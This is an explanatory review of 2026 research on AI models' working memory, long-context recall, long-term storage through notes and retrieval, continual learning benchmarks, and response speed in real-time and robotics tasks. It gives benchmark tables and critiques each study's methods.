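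The same kind of stream can test memory for old information if the question asks for the first value instead of the latest. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models both questions. Average accuracy for the first value fell from 96% with 50 values per category to 25% with 300. For the latest value, it fell from 94% with three values to 3% with 300. All 39 models did better with the first value, whereas in people new information usually disrupts memory of old information more than old information disrupts memory of new.

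The gap between accuracy on first and latest values varies widely between models. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each accuracy curve as the area under it, with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. Wang and Sun suggest that the weakness is inherent in the transformer, the design that nearly all these models share. If Claude's score is right, the design can't fully explain the weakness. Individual scores need some caution, because GPT-5 and o1 have the same first-value score. The formula shouldn't allow this, since GPT-5 got 38% right at the heaviest load and o1 got 100%.

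In neither study did the length of a model's context window predict how well it resisted interference.

### Long documents

Accuracy often falls as a document gets longer, a decline known as "context rot". The company Chroma found it in all 18 models it tested in 2025. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

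Models can fail to recall a fact from a long text because of similar statements in it rather than because of its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small open models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was neutral, even at 32,000 tokens, but accuracy was between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above when the surrounding text contained similar statements.

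Almost all of that loss came from texts that gave the river a second code. Statements about the codes of other things did little harm, at least in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. But Liu's question doesn't specify which of the river's codes is the right one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Wang and Sun avoid this problem by asking for the latest value. Liu's experiment is therefore better evidence that neutral text is harmless than that competing codes are harmful. Length alone may still matter in other tasks. Padding exam questions to 4,096 tokens with blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

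Searching is harder when the question and the answer share no words. If a document mentions that Marta lives opposite the Rijksmuseum, a model asked who lives in Amsterdam can't find her by looking for "Amsterdam". It has to connect the museum with the city while it searches. The NoLiMa benchmark tests this, and Liu notes that accuracy falls faster with length without matching words. *General Decision Models* (2026) used a multiple-choice version in October 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, two recent Chinese models, lost accuracy as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current context windows hold. On another benchmark, both models made least use of facts in the middle of the text.

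How much a model loses on longer texts also depends on the task. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. Each score is an average over all lengths up to a limit, with more weight on the longer ones. When the limit rose from 128,000 tokens to a million, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving passages fell from 85.0 to 49.7, but it still scored 98.3 at learning a task from examples in the text. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but that figure is misleading because its context window holds only 256,000 tokens. The testers cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model, so in many cases the answer may have been missing.

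The newest results are much better. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The test therefore measures how well a model handles interference between similar items as well as length. The table gives scores for conversations of close to one million tokens. The first three scores come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

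| Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 |

OpenAI's best score at this length rose by about 60 points between March and September 2026. Willison (2026) comments in *GPT-6 Astra* that the company may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long contexts. But MRCR's eight similar requests are far fewer than the hundreds of rival values in Wang and Sun's streams, so a perfect MRCR score wouldn't show that a model can handle that many.

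### Pictures, sounds and videos

A model may score poorly at remembering pictures or sounds because it perceives them poorly. This may explain GPT-5's low marks for visual and auditory working memory. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' items, the model hears the notes C, E, G, F, A and then C, E, F, G, A, and must say whether the two sequences are the same. The swap is obvious when the letters are typed out. A model that fails only with the recording may have a poor memory for sounds, or it may be unable to tell F from G. The same uncertainty applies to RAIL, where no model matched people at remembering sounds without words.

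Matched tests, which present the same items in several forms, can separate the two. In a hypothetical memory test with 20 pictures of objects, a model scores 60% with the pictures, 85% with the names it gave the pictures itself, and 95% with the correct names. It loses ten points because it misidentifies some objects, and 25 because it handles pictures less well than words, even when it can identify the objects. Only the remaining five points reflect a weakness that persists when everything is typed.

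Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, use a design close to this one. In their version of n-back, an X appears in one cell of a grid, and the model decides whether it was in the same cell *n* steps earlier. The model gets the same sequence of grids either as typed characters or as images. When asked where the X was in a single grid, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right for 77% to 82% of the images, depending on the size of the grid, but for only 54% to 70% of the typed grids. It still did clearly better with typed grids in the n-back test.

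Poor vision therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. The check isn't perfect, because a model can compare two typed grids character by character without working out which row and column the X is in. A more basic problem was that the model's preferences still fitted 1-back best when it was told to do 2-back or 3-back. Its low scores on those harder versions therefore reflect a failure to do the task rather than forgetting. Two other pairs of open models also did better with text, but none of the models is recent.

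Video tests include stronger models. In *M³Eval*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) joined two similar videos end to end and asked multiple-choice questions about one of them. Two of the three wrong options described something from the other video.

| | Second video | First video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.6 | 40.0 |

People remembered the second video much better than the first. The models showed the same tendency, but more weakly. With streams of text, they show the opposite tendency. The percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests that each column covers 55 questions. If so, Gemini's scores on the two videos differ by five questions.

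When Gemini and GPT-5.4 answered wrongly, each chose a detail from the wrong video 67% of the time. Picking a wrong option at random would give that result two thirds of the time, since two of the three wrong options came from that video. A model that mixed up the two videos would choose those details more often. The errors look more like guessing than like confusion between two memories, and a model might guess because it had missed the detail in the first place.

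The benchmark also has an n-back test with video clips, in which the model says whether the last clip shows the same kind of scene or action as the one *n* clips earlier. Models again did far worse than people. To find out whether poor memory was the cause, the researchers would have to repeat the test with a written label for each clip.

### Does written reasoning count as working memory?

A person who used a notepad during an operation span test would be cheating. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has something like a notepad, and researchers disagree about whether to treat this written reasoning as part of the model's memory.

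*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the strict view that a fair test needs information nobody has written down, because a model can look up anything in its context. For example, the tester tells the model to think of a number from one to ten without revealing it, then asks whether it is four. A "no" proves nothing, since the model may not have any number in mind. But the tester can repeat the conversation many times, asking about different numbers. If the model always settles on one number, its chances of saying "yes" to each of the ten should add up to 1, whereas they will add up to much less if it has no number and tends to say "no". The study concludes that models fail to keep such a hidden state. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) proposes giving language agents a private working memory as a remedy, since playing fairly requires whoever sets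 the puzzle to choose a word at the start and stick to it without showing it to the other player.

The opposing view is that anything that holds and updates information during a task counts as working memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines it, for AI systems, as the mechanisms that actively manage the context during a single episode. Text that a model writes, consults and revises while working out an answer fits that definition. Such text can also make a very large difference to performance, as higher reasoning effort did for GPT-6.2 Astra on the symbolic tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*.

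But writing doesn't help with everything that working memory does in people. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reason before answering, and in three of the pairs the reasoning version was no better at finding the latest values. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, o1 ranked first of 39 models for first values and 35th for latest ones. This may be because of when the models write. A model that edits a string can write down each intermediate result and work from it. In the streams, it starts writing only after it has read everything, so it has to pick out the latest value before it can note it down. It could copy out the whole stream and update a table as it goes, as in the example above, but 46 categories with 100 values each would mean 4,600 entries, and some of the reasoning models ran out of room at about that point. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer one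 might write more compact notes.

Hidden notes would be enough for a model to handle the secret number and Hangman tests. Willison describes an OpenAI harness that keeps a model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. A model in such a harness could write down its Hangman word at the start of the game and check it at every guess, as a careful person with a poor memory would.

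## Keeping new information: tests of long-term memory

A harness that carries a Hangman word from one request to the next could also carry a fact about the user into a later session. Without that help, a model starts every session with its weights and an empty context window. It can still recall facts it learned in training, such as the capital of Mongolia, but not what the user said in an earlier session, such as their dog's name.

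Hendrycks and colleagues score memory retrieval and storage separately. Retrieval means recalling what the model learned in training. In one test, the model has 60 seconds to list words that rhyme with "tone". Storage means retaining what it learns afterwards. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got some points for retrieval but none for storage.

### Why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero

Of the ten points for storage, four are for linking things that had no connection before, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for remembering something exactly. The tests include these:

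- The AI hears several voices, each with a name. After 48 hours' worth of other experience, it hears a voice again and has to name the speaker.
- The user teaches it a procedure for cleaning a certain type of dataset. After a week's worth of experience, it gets such a dataset and is simply told to clean it.
- The user asks for a particular sign-off in formal emails. A week later the AI has to use it without a reminder.
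- It reads a 3,000-word story or watches a film, and later answers questions about the characters' motives.
- It sees a circuit diagram and has to redraw it two days later.

Each test takes place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Under those rules, a model with fixed weights can hardly score above zero, no matter how short the delay.

Products can do better on memory tests than the models inside them. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT in August 2024, when it could already save facts about its users. It correctly answered 58% of the questions about earlier conversations. The zeros therefore make most sense as scores for the models without that feature. The rule about external tools doesn't settle whether the memory feature was excluded, because its only example is internet search.

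Most people would not get full marks on these tests. One requires the AI to recall at least 90% of a set of 10 to 20 words after two days, and most adults would presumably fail that after reading the words once.

### Three ways to store information outside the weights

Suppose a user asks an assistant about restaurants in March and mentions having given up fish. In June, the same user asks it to plan a dinner. The assistant could have access to the March remark in several ways when it plans the menu.

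The simplest method is a longer context. The harness saves every conversation and puts them all in front of the new request. Saving loses nothing, but the model has to process the whole history again in each session, and it may overlook a single remark in a long text. Once the history outgrows the context window, the harness has to drop part of it. The harness in *Memory Tax* (2026) drops the oldest part first, which here might be the conversation about the harbour.

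Retrieval avoids reading everything:

1. The harness cuts past conversations into pieces, such as one message and its reply.
2. A small model computes a vector for each piece, and the harness stores the vectors with the text.
3. In June the harness computes a vector for the new request and picks the pieces with the most similar vectors.
4. The assistant's model reads those pieces along with the request.

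This is quick and takes little compute, but "plan a dinner for Saturday" may be closer to a dozen old conversations about recipes than to one about the harbour. *EvalMem* (2026) traced errors in several memory systems to the stage that caused them, most often retrieval, although it mainly used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The model also has to make good use of what it retrieves, and Wu and colleagues raised accuracy by as much as ten points just by changing how the model read the pieces it had found.

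The third way is for the model to write summaries. At the end of the March session it writes "doesn't eat fish", and the harness loads the note in June. Notes are short, so reading them takes little computation, but writing them takes extra, and the model has to predict in March what will matter in June. In the 2024 tests, ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as a chat went on, and Coze, another commercial assistant, often failed to record things that users mentioned indirectly. Notes can also go out of date, as this one would if the user started eating fish again. Wu and colleagues found that reducing conversations to separate facts lowered overall accuracy, though it helped with questions that draw on several conversations.

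### Updating the weights, and losing old skills

Developers can also train the model on what happened. They turn the March conversation into examples, such as a dinner request paired with a good menu without fish, and adjust the weights until the model produces similar menus. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter, that keeps changing with experience. The assistant then doesn't need to search or reload anything in June. But training takes more computation than saving a note, and each user would need a separate add-on so that one person's diet doesn't change everyone's menus.

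The typical failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery to 1989, when researchers trained networks on one task after another and found that later updates could overwrite earlier knowledge. For example, suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 for the inputs (1, 1). If it is then trained only to answer 2 for (1, 0), *w*₁ rises to 2, and the network wrongly answers 3 for (1, 1).

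The network is now trained to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Training changes only *w*₁, because the second input is zero and *w*₂ has no effect on the error. When *w*₁ reaches 3, the new answer is right, but the old inputs now give 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. The weights 3 and −1 would get both right, and training on the old and new examples together can find them.

This remedy is called replay, and it works only if somebody has kept suitable old examples. Other methods from 2016 and 2017 discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or add new parts to the network. More recent ones freeze the original weights and train a small extra set. This protects the original skills, though later training may still overwrite what the extra set learned earlier. The 2026 benchmarks described below all keep the weights fixed, so they can't show whether training would work better than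 notes.

### LongMemEval, then and now

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of conversations between a user and an assistant. The standard history has about 50 conversations and 115,000 tokens. Users reveal facts in passing, for instance by asking about insurance for a car they have just bought. Some questions require facts from several conversations, and some depend on dates or on facts that have changed. Others ask about things the user never mentioned, and the right answer is "I don't know".

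In 2024 people typed much shorter histories, of three to six conversations, into the two commercial assistants and asked 97 of the questions in a new session. ChatGPT running GPT-4o got 57.7% right, and Coze with the same model got 33.0%. GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it had the conversations in its context window, so most of the loss came from the saved notes. ChatGPT did better with the weaker GPT-4o-mini (71.1%). GPT-4o also did worse with long contexts, scoring 87.0% when it read only the relevant conversations and 60.6% when it read the full 115,000 tokens.

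Scores from 2026 range widely.

| Memory | Model | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero Memory | GPT-5.5 | 95.6 |
| Whole history in context | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6 |
| StateMem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6 |
| Mem0 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.4 |
| StateMem | Qwen3.5-9B | 58.0 |

The top score comes from *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a paper by the system's developers. The other scores come from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), which tested the models with reasoning switched off. The Agent Zero Memory system scored at least 92.2% with each of eight models, and the paper concludes that the memory system determines the quality. The model seems to matter too, since StateMem scored 7.6 points higher in the table with DeepSeek than with Qwen.

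*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) found that no single way of supplying the history worked best for all four models. Given only the most recent context, a Mistral model scored 66.4% and a Qwen model scored 9.0%.

The benchmark has also become a weaker test of storage, because current models with one-million-token windows can read an entire 115,000-token history.

### Histories too long to read

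*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses histories of about 25 million and 115 million tokens that record, with screenshots, software agents working in an online shop, a forum and a company's service desk. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, such as where a button is, what happens after a click, or which routine step tends to fail. Each memory system goes through the records in order. For each question, it then passes at most 200,000 tokens of evidence to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which answers.

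| Memory system | 25 million tokens | 115 million tokens | Seconds per question (115 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Simple retrieval with notes | 51.0 | 45.9 | 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R (retrieval in several stages) | 58.6 | 57.0 | 25.8 |
| Codex (searches the records as files) | 69.9 | 68.7 | 185.8 |
| AgentRunbook-C (Codex with guidance) | 74.9 | 70.1 | 139.9 |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the researchers built both versions of AgentRunbook. The agents that open and search files are clearly more accurate, but they take two to three minutes per question. Some of their lead may come from using a stronger model to direct the search, GPT-5.4-mini with very high reasoning effort, while the retrieval systems used Qwen3.5-9B. All the systems handled longer histories fairly well, losing between one and five points when the history became 4.6 times as long.

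Codex did worst on questions about pitfalls, getting 51.7% of them right with the longer history. It did no better when the researchers gave it the relevant records, so its difficulty was working out what had gone wrong in the records, not finding them. On questions about fixed features of a page, it scored 98.6% when given the relevant records and 78.3% when it had to find them.

### Learning from a series of tasks

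Remembering a fact is different from getting better at a job. An agent that does well on its fortieth task may have learned from the first 39, or it may have been good all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh every time. They measured the normalized gain:

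gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. If it uses 12 queries without experience and 9 with it, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the maximum reward is 1, the gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%.

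That is about what the best system achieved across all six tasks. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code (a coding agent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notes by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
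| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notes by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Notes by the model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Whole history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. The plain history did beat notes and playbooks with Claude and GPT-5.4, but Mem0 had the same gain as the plain history, and notes were slightly ahead with Gemini. The sequences also contain only tens of problems, while an assistant that works for a year can't keep its whole history in its context window.

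Halfway through the database task, the tables get new names and some columns get a new format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Systems often kept relying on mistaken early conclusions even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues examined what survives such changes by looking at the first problem after each change, where only older knowledge can help, separately from the problems that follow. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes preserved the most across changes, while the plain history allowed faster adaptation afterwards. GPT-5.4 with the plain history kept almost nothing from before a change. On a task about epidemiological studies, even the top-ranked system hardly learned, although experts had judged the task learnable.

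*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on 120 professional tasks with five levels each. An agent must pass one level to unlock the next, and later levels build on earlier work. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes that an old processor design needs, and four levels later it writes a notice to customers about the same bugs. An AI grader checks about 27 requirements per submission, and the agent fails the level if it misses any of them.

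| System | Levels passed, one try | Levels passed, second try after feedback | Tasks finished, second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |

These scores don't measure learning, because nobody ran the same systems with their memory erased between tasks, as the authors acknowledge. An agent that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each level would pass 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks, close to Claude Opus 5's results. With a second try, Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, and 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth levels it reached. Its pass rate didn't improve steadily, but the later levels have more requirements, which could hide some learning.

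### Testing the model or the whole system

Hendrycks and colleagues define storage as acquiring new information from experience and stably retaining it. They regard long contexts and retrieval as workarounds that make up for the lack of this ability without providing it. If an assistant finds "doesn't eat fish" in its notes and plans a vegetarian dinner, they would presumably say it hasn't remembered. They predict that such substitutes will fail as experience accumulates, and add that looking facts up in a database can't replace a memory integrated with everything else the AI knows.

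Burnell and colleagues would test the assistant together with its notes, for the practical reasons that people use the whole system and that its parts may be impossible to separate. They also want, on principle, an evaluation to measure what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism, and they note that terms such as "long-term memory" describe mechanisms of the human brain that an AI may not share.

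The evidence on Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction is mixed. A one-sentence note can completely preserve a preference about fish. Simple retrieval searched 115 million tokens in a third of a second, so the amount of experience isn't an obstacle in itself, although the systems missed many answers. Skills are harder to write down, and the best gain from experience was only about a quarter of what was possible, which supports the prediction. But without a comparable test of weight updates, we don't know whether an integrated memory would do better.

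This assistant's notes are easy to separate from the rest of the system, because a tester can delete the note and ask for the dinner again. If the new menu includes salmon, the preference that had excluded it was stored in the note.

Deleting notes also helps with a difficulty that Burnell and colleagues raise about their own approach. A system that looks up a historical date on the internet shows that it can search, but this isn't evidence that it can remember. The date would be online even if the system had never had an earlier session, whereas the note about fish exists only because the assistant talked to the user in March and wrote down what it heard. The note can therefore count as memory even if the internet doesn't.

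The comparison with people also depends on which tools they have. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the assistant, and a person with a notebook would find the preference as easily as the assistant does. The test would then compare how well each takes and searches notes. Without a notebook, most people would do worse than the assistant at recalling a phone number two days later.

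A system's score depends partly on its harness. On *Continual Learning Exam*, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% with OpenClaw, though the gap may reflect differences between the harnesses other than memory. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depended on the harness. Every bare model with fixed weights gets zero, so that result can't show which models make better use of experience. Running the same system with its notes and again with the notes erased can show that.

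## Speed, and tasks that must be done in real time

The most accurate memory systems took two to three minutes to answer a question. That may be acceptable for a question about a web page, but it is far too long for a telephone conversation or for a robot that is losing its balance, which has only a fraction of a second to react.

### What speed means for people and for models

Psychologists measure mental speed with tasks so simple that almost everyone would get them right with unlimited time, such as finding the two identical numbers in each row on a page. The score is how many items a person completes before time runs out.

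A language model's response time has several parts. The request has to travel to a data centre and the reply has to travel back, which is the network delay. The model processes the input, then produces tokens one after another, first any thinking tokens and then the answer. Roughly:

time = network delay + time to process the input + (thinking tokens + answer tokens) / tokens per second

"Time to the first token", a common measure of speed, can be much shorter than the wait for the answer, because a model may write thinking tokens first. Suppose, using invented figures, that the network delay is 0.1 seconds, processing the input takes 0.4 seconds, and the model produces 100 tokens per second. The first token comes after about 0.5 seconds. If the model writes 200 thinking tokens before it answers, the user sees the first word of the answer after about 2.5 seconds, and a 20-token answer is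 complete after about 2.7 seconds.

The same weights run faster on better chips. A smaller model usually produces more tokens per second on the same chips, because each token takes less computation. The number of thinking tokens depends on how the developer trained the model and on the effort setting.

### A separate ability, or a property of every ability

Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten domains because CHC theory does. GPT-4 and GPT-5 received the same speed score, although GPT-4 couldn't process images or sound at all and GPT-5 could, but slowly. A slow model can also lose points in other domains, because the hearing score includes holding a conversation without long delays and the retrieval score includes listing ideas within a time limit.

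Burnell and colleagues would measure speed alongside every faculty because it depends partly on hardware. They accept that speed is also partly mental, since a good strategy can solve a problem in fewer steps. They point out that a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, and that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

Measuring speed separately for each faculty seems more informative than using a single speed score. GPT-5 reads and writes text quickly but handles images slowly, and that difference is lost in a single score. A single score could also rise just because the developer moved the model to a faster data centre. That would be an improvement for someone choosing a product, but it wouldn't mean the model itself had changed.

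### One minute for a person, 200 or 10,000 tokens for a model

*Humanity's First Exam* allows a rough comparison with people. The people who checked its questions took a median of one minute on those about vision and space. For the models, Kelly and colleagues give the average number of thinking tokens, which must be divided by an output rate to get a time. The table uses an illustrative rate of 100 tokens per second for every model, though actual rates differ. The last column, which doesn't depend on this assumption, gives the rate each model would need to finish thinking in one minute.

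| Model | Thinking tokens | Seconds at 100 tokens per second | Tokens per second needed to finish in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 204 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 382 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,951 | 30 | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6,616 | 66 | 110 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 9,852 | 99 | 164 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13,351 | 134 | 223 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 13,775 | 138 | 230 |

GPT-6.2 Astra would beat the typical person even at four tokens per second. Gemini 4 Neon, which is only one percentage point less accurate on a single try, would need more than 160 tokens per second to do the same.

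Comparisons between companies are loose because each company divides text into tokens differently and has its own rules for what it reports as thinking. Kelly and colleagues warn that the counts aren't directly comparable. The human times are also rough. Their lower quartile and median are both one minute, so the checkers probably logged whole minutes. The models' figures are averages over all the questions, including text-only ones, and a few very long attempts can raise an average a lot. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering on 2.0% of its tries.

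Comparisons between models from the same company are safer, and in these the newer models wrote fewer tokens and were more reliable. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average fell from 382 tokens to 204, while reliability (the chance of getting all sixteen answers right) rose by nine points. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the average fell from 4,665 tokens to 2,951, while reliability rose by 24 points. A smaller model is not necessarily quicker. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 4.5 times as many tokens as Fable 5.2, so it would have to produce them 4.5 times as fast to finish thinking in the same time.

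### What extra thinking time buys

With low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra used only 14 thinking tokens on average, but its reliability dropped by 18 to 20 points. At 100 tokens per second, using low effort would save about two seconds. Gemini 4 Neon was as reliable with low effort as with the highest, to within the margin of error, so its longest deliberations had no measurable benefit on the exam.

The exam sets no deadline for each answer, so its scores don't measure how well a model performs when a late answer is useless, as it can be in conversation. A voice assistant that must start replying within half a second and produces 100 tokens per second can use at most 50 thinking tokens, and fewer after allowing for network delay. GPT-6.2 Astra would be within that limit when it uses 14 tokens but not when it uses 204.

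### When the world keeps moving

Experimenters who test a model on a moving scene can pause the scene while the model thinks or let it run. Suppose a ball rolls towards a robot at one metre per second, and the model takes two seconds to decide where to put the robot's hand. If the scene keeps running, the ball moves two metres in that time, and a decision that would have worked in a paused scene fails. A paused test measures what the model would do with infinitely fast hardware. Running the same task both ways would show how much of a model's failure comes from slowness.

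Anthropic paused its robot simulator between the models' commands because the models would otherwise have reacted too slowly. Without such pauses, a model can fail because it is too slow. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes an attempt to let GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking with 50 commands per second. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model couldn't compute the commands fast enough. At 50 commands per second, each command has to be ready within 20 milliseconds, and a model that generates 100 tokens per second can produce only two tokens in that time.

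The same model did well when it could take its time. Using a robot arm, it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but it fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The article attributes the failures to poor control of contact and force.

### A humanoid robot with ten tasks

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test, from November. Each model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test has ten household and light industrial tasks, and works as follows:

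1. The model practises a task five times, each time in a new scene.
2. It keeps only the notes and programs that it has written.
3. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, and starts each one with a fresh copy of those files.

| Model | Full successes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
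| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All the models could walk to a goal without disturbing the packages in the way. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

These scores measure control rather than speed. The success criteria for the nine tasks done with the hands include no time limits. In the piano task, for example, the last keys pressed have to match the melody, but the robot can play it at any tempo. The 61 successes would be evidence of real-time skill only if the simulated world kept moving while the model was thinking.

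### Slow because it fails, or slow because it thinks

Robot tests that do report time can give a misleading impression of how slowly a model works. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by a company that evaluates robot software, the best language model needs about 30 minutes and $115 for each of the hardest tasks it completes on real robots. But it completes only one in ten, and the figure includes the time spent on failures:

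time per completed task = time per attempt / success rate

If completing a task takes thirty minutes at a success rate of 10%, each attempt takes about three minutes. Playground predicts that the time per completed task could fall to about three minutes within a year if the model succeeded nine times out of ten, though the attempts would be no faster. The prediction also extends the pace of less than three months over a full year. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would complete about a quarter of the tasks, at roughly 12 minutes each.

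The harness also makes a difference. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports an experiment on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot benchmark, in which researchers removed the feedback about how far each movement missed its target.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Decisions per task | 16.7 | 35.6 |
| Minutes per task | 32.5 | 58.3 |
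| Minutes per decision | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The last row follows from the two above it. Without feedback, each decision took slightly less time, and the task took longer only because the system needed twice as many decisions.

Models can also be much faster than people at robotics work that is mostly writing software. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, teams of people had to work out how to connect to a robot dog and then get it to carry out a series of tasks. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did everything the teams had managed, without human help and about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. It still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely.

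### From seeing to acting

A robot can also fail because the model chooses the wrong action even though it sees the scene correctly. *ROSE* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the step from seeing to acting separately. The model is shown a grid in which most cells contain the same symbol and a few contain a slightly different one. It must either count the cells that differ in some region or give their exact coordinates.

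Suppose the odd cells are in row 1, column 4; row 3, column 2; and row 5, column 5. For the first three rows, a model should count two odd cells and click those two. If it misses one and picks a normal cell instead, its count is still right but one of its clicks is wrong. Correct counts are therefore weak evidence that a model can locate things.

Accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 points from counting to clicking within a region. The gap remained when Wang and colleagues looked only at scenes and regions that the model had counted correctly. Tests with clicks across the whole grid showed that trouble with coordinates explained only part of the gap. Some models could find all the odd cells but failed to select the ones in the region. Over all the tasks, GPT-5.5 got 92.2% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.4%, and the other seven models between 14.3% and 50.3%. One trained person, who could zoom in, got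 98.8%.

Wang and colleagues turned off thinking in every model that allowed it, much as a robot that has to act at once would have no time to think. They didn't repeat the test with thinking on, so their results don't show how much of the gap a few seconds of thinking would close.

### A limit of the model, or a price that can fall

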